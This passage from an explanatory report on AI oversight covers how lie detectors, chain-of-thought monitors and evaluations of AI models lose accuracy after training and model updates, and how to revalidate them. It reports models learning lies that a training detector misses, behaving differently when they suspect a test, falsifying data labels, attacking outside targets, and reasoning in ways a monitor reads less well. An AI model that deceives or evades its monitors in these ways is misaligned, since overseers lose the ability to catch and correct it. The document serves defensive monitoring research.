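
| Training method | Detector's TPR during labelling | Share of answers that were lies |
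|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

When the detector's TPR was below about 70%, models trained with GRPO lied in the great majority of their answers, and the detector used in training missed nearly all of these lies. When the TPR was high, the detector probably missed too few lies for the model to learn from. *Avoiding AI Deception*, FAR.AI's summary of the study, reports that models trained with DPO lied about half as often on average, and never in more than 65% of answers.

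It also mattered how closely the training held the model to an honest starting point. GRPO maximises

$$J = R - \beta D$$

where $R$ is the reward, $D$ measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of a reference model, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. With a detector TPR of about 68%, a stronger penalty reduced the share of lies from as much as 95% to about 25%. With a TPR of about 91%, the penalty made much less difference.

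Cundy and Gleave recommend a true positive rate above 90%, a method like DPO and a strong penalty. These recommendations come from one dataset, small models and simulated labellers, so they may not hold elsewhere. Detectors tend to work better on larger models, but larger models may need fewer examples to learn which lies succeed. Developers of the most capable models also tend to use weaker penalties.

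The detector in this study always read the original model's activations, even when scoring answers from a trained one. The study therefore shows that a model can learn to write lies that a fixed probe misses, but not whether a probe on the trained model's own activations would have missed them too.

A detector can also lose accuracy when the training succeeds. Let $t$ be its TPR before training. Suppose training removes a share $a$ of the lies it would have caught and a share $b$ of those it would have missed. Its TPR on the remaining lies is

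$$\frac{t(1-a)}{t(1-a) + (1-t)(1-b)}$$

If $t$ is 90%, $a$ is 95% and $b$ is 50%, then 1,000 lies fall to 95, but the detector now catches only 47% of those that remain. A developer who still assumed a TPR of 90% would badly underestimate how many lies the detector was missing.

A detector used in training needs to be validated again, on fresh cases from the trained model, before anyone relies on it for monitoring. In one of Cundy and Gleave's deceptive models, many lies scored below the threshold but well above truthful answers, so a lower threshold would have caught more lies but also raised more false alarms. They also advise keeping another monitor out of training to check whether the model has adapted. This monitor should use different training data and preferably a different method, or it may miss the same lies as the first detector. If a team repeatedly picks the training run that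 sets off the fewest of this monitor's alarms, the monitor is in effect part of training.

### Behaviour under test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) compares its effects to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Software in the cars detected the laboratory test and adjusted the engine, so emissions were far lower in the test than on the road. An independent on-road study documented the difference before regulators acted.

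Ferrara's definition of a *defeat device* in AI has three parts. Some feature of the input distinguishes tests from real use, the model's behaviour depends on that feature without anyone declaring it, and the model scores better in tests as a result. If $\varphi$ is the test's pass criterion, the last condition is

$$E_{\text{test}}[\varphi] - E_{\text{use}}[\varphi] > 0$$

The definition doesn't require intent. Ferrara argues that ordinary training can produce such behaviour because it rewards whatever scores well under evaluation. This is a hypothesis based on other researchers' experiments, some of them disputed. The paper reports no new experiments.

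A detector can perform worse in real use than in tests because the cases differ. Suppose a probe catches 90% of deceptions in which the model suspects it is being tested and 40% of the others. If the model suspects this in 70% of the deceptive test cases but only 10% of the real ones, the probe's true positive rate falls from 75% in testing to 45% in use. OpenAI's models have shown differences in test awareness roughly this large between one test and real coding work.

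Outside testers of GPT-6 Astra had the same difficulty. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research had three days to test the model and found that it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% of samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at a higher one, Astra wrote that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

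Awareness of being tested could also make a model behave worse. In AISI's simulated hacking tasks, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access. It often considered that the environment might be fake, but AISI doesn't know how much this influenced its behaviour. A model that attacks only what it correctly believes to be simulated would be less dangerous than those 60 runs suggest.

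AI developers can compare a detector's results on tests with its results on stored episodes from real use, where models seem to suspect a test less often. Regulators began to make a similar comparison between laboratory and road emissions after the Volkswagen scandal. If real cases are too rare, developers can use simulated continuations of real tasks, as OpenAI did to compare Astra with Sol. A judge shown the original and simulated runs side by side picked Astra's simulated run as the real one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

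Ferrara also proposes changing one possible cue at a time, such as the user's apparent identity or signs of oversight, while keeping the task the same. Nobody has validated this protocol, and it would miss any cue the tester didn't think to vary.

### How Astra became harder to monitor

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that the leading reasoning models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning. This was reassuring because a model that can't control its reasoning is less able to mislead a monitor that reads it. Six months later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* stated that Astra was less monitorable than Sol. Astra controlled its reasoning better and was less likely to include incriminating information in it.

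OpenAI tested whether models could follow instructions about how to write their reasoning. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5.

OpenAI also used Sol as the monitor in tests that did not instruct either model to evade it. The measure combined the TPR with the share of controls that the monitor correctly left unflagged.

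| What the monitor read | Result for Astra compared with Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the fall occurred because Astra wrote less reasoning, sometimes almost none. In several tests the difference largely disappeared when the two models' reasoning was equally long, but in two it remained. The better result for actions is only partly encouraging. In one test, Astra scored higher because it hid a violation less well than Sol did. In others, it scored higher because the monitor had misjudged Sol.

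OpenAI adds that its concerns rest largely on tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. It also found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. These are good reasons not to conclude that Astra evades oversight in ordinary use. But the earlier validation still doesn't carry over to Astra, because the chain of thought also became less informative in tests without instructions to evade monitoring. A developer who had measured a monitor's TPR on Sol and applied it to Astra would probably have overestimated how much the monitor could catch from Astra's reasoning.

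Training against a detector does not seem to explain the change either. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the content of Astra's reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) had warned that this kind of monitoring might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) has since identified some of those decisions. Better pretraining and some architecture changes help models solve problems without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and model-generated training data can increase models' control over their written reasoning. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale.

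### Which phase to return to

A reasonable rule is to return to the earliest phase whose evidence depends on what has changed, then repeat the later phases as needed. The table applies this rule to common changes. Like the phases, the rule is an adaptation.

| What changed | What the developer can keep | Return to |
|---|---|---|
| The detector, but not the monitored model | Stored episodes and their labels | Phase 3, on the same episodes |
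| The agent's tools or type of work | The detector, provisionally | Phase 3, with new episodes |
| Further training of the monitored model | Labelled texts and the old probe as a starting point | Phase 2, with cases from the new checkpoint |
| A new monitored model, watched by a black-box monitor | The monitor and labelled texts | Phase 2 |
| A new monitored model, watched by a probe | Labelled texts and the fitting method | Phase 1 |
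| Training that used the detector's alarms | A separate monitor kept out of training | Phase 2, then new cases in phase 3 |
| A large rise in evaluation awareness | The FPR from real traffic, if the threshold is unchanged | Phase 3, with episodes from real use |
| The response to alarms | The TPR and FPR | Phase 4 for timing, then phase 5 |

Developers update models too often to run a full study after every change, so they need a quick check for small updates. Suppose a monitor's TPR was 80% in the original study. After each update, the developer could have the new checkpoint produce 100 known positive cases and require the monitor to catch at least 73. An unchanged monitor would pass about 97% of the time, and one whose TPR had fallen to 60% would almost always fail. But a monitor whose TPR had fallen to 70% would still pass about 29% of the time, so small losses could build up unnoticed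 over several updates. The developer should therefore compare each result with the original study, not with the previous update.

Developers can automate much of revalidation, which is the best reply to the objection about speed. Software can refit a probe, reset its threshold and score thousands of stored episodes, whereas studies of medical tests may have to wait for patients to fall ill. Developers can begin on a late training checkpoint and confirm the results on the final one. They can also delay using a new model until they have revalidated its detector. OpenAI already required Astra to pass alignment tests before internal use and restricted its early deployment, and a developer could add a minimum TPR for the detector to such requirements.

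Labelling subtle cases and waiting for rare ones will remain slow. Phase 5 could keep pace with model changes if the trial tested a routine instead of one detector. Each time the model changed, staff would revalidate the monitor and then resume acting on its alarms. The result would apply to the routine as a whole, but it could hide a failure on the newest model. If a trial with 66 incidents covered three models equally, each would have about 22, too few to show whether monitoring still worked on the newest.
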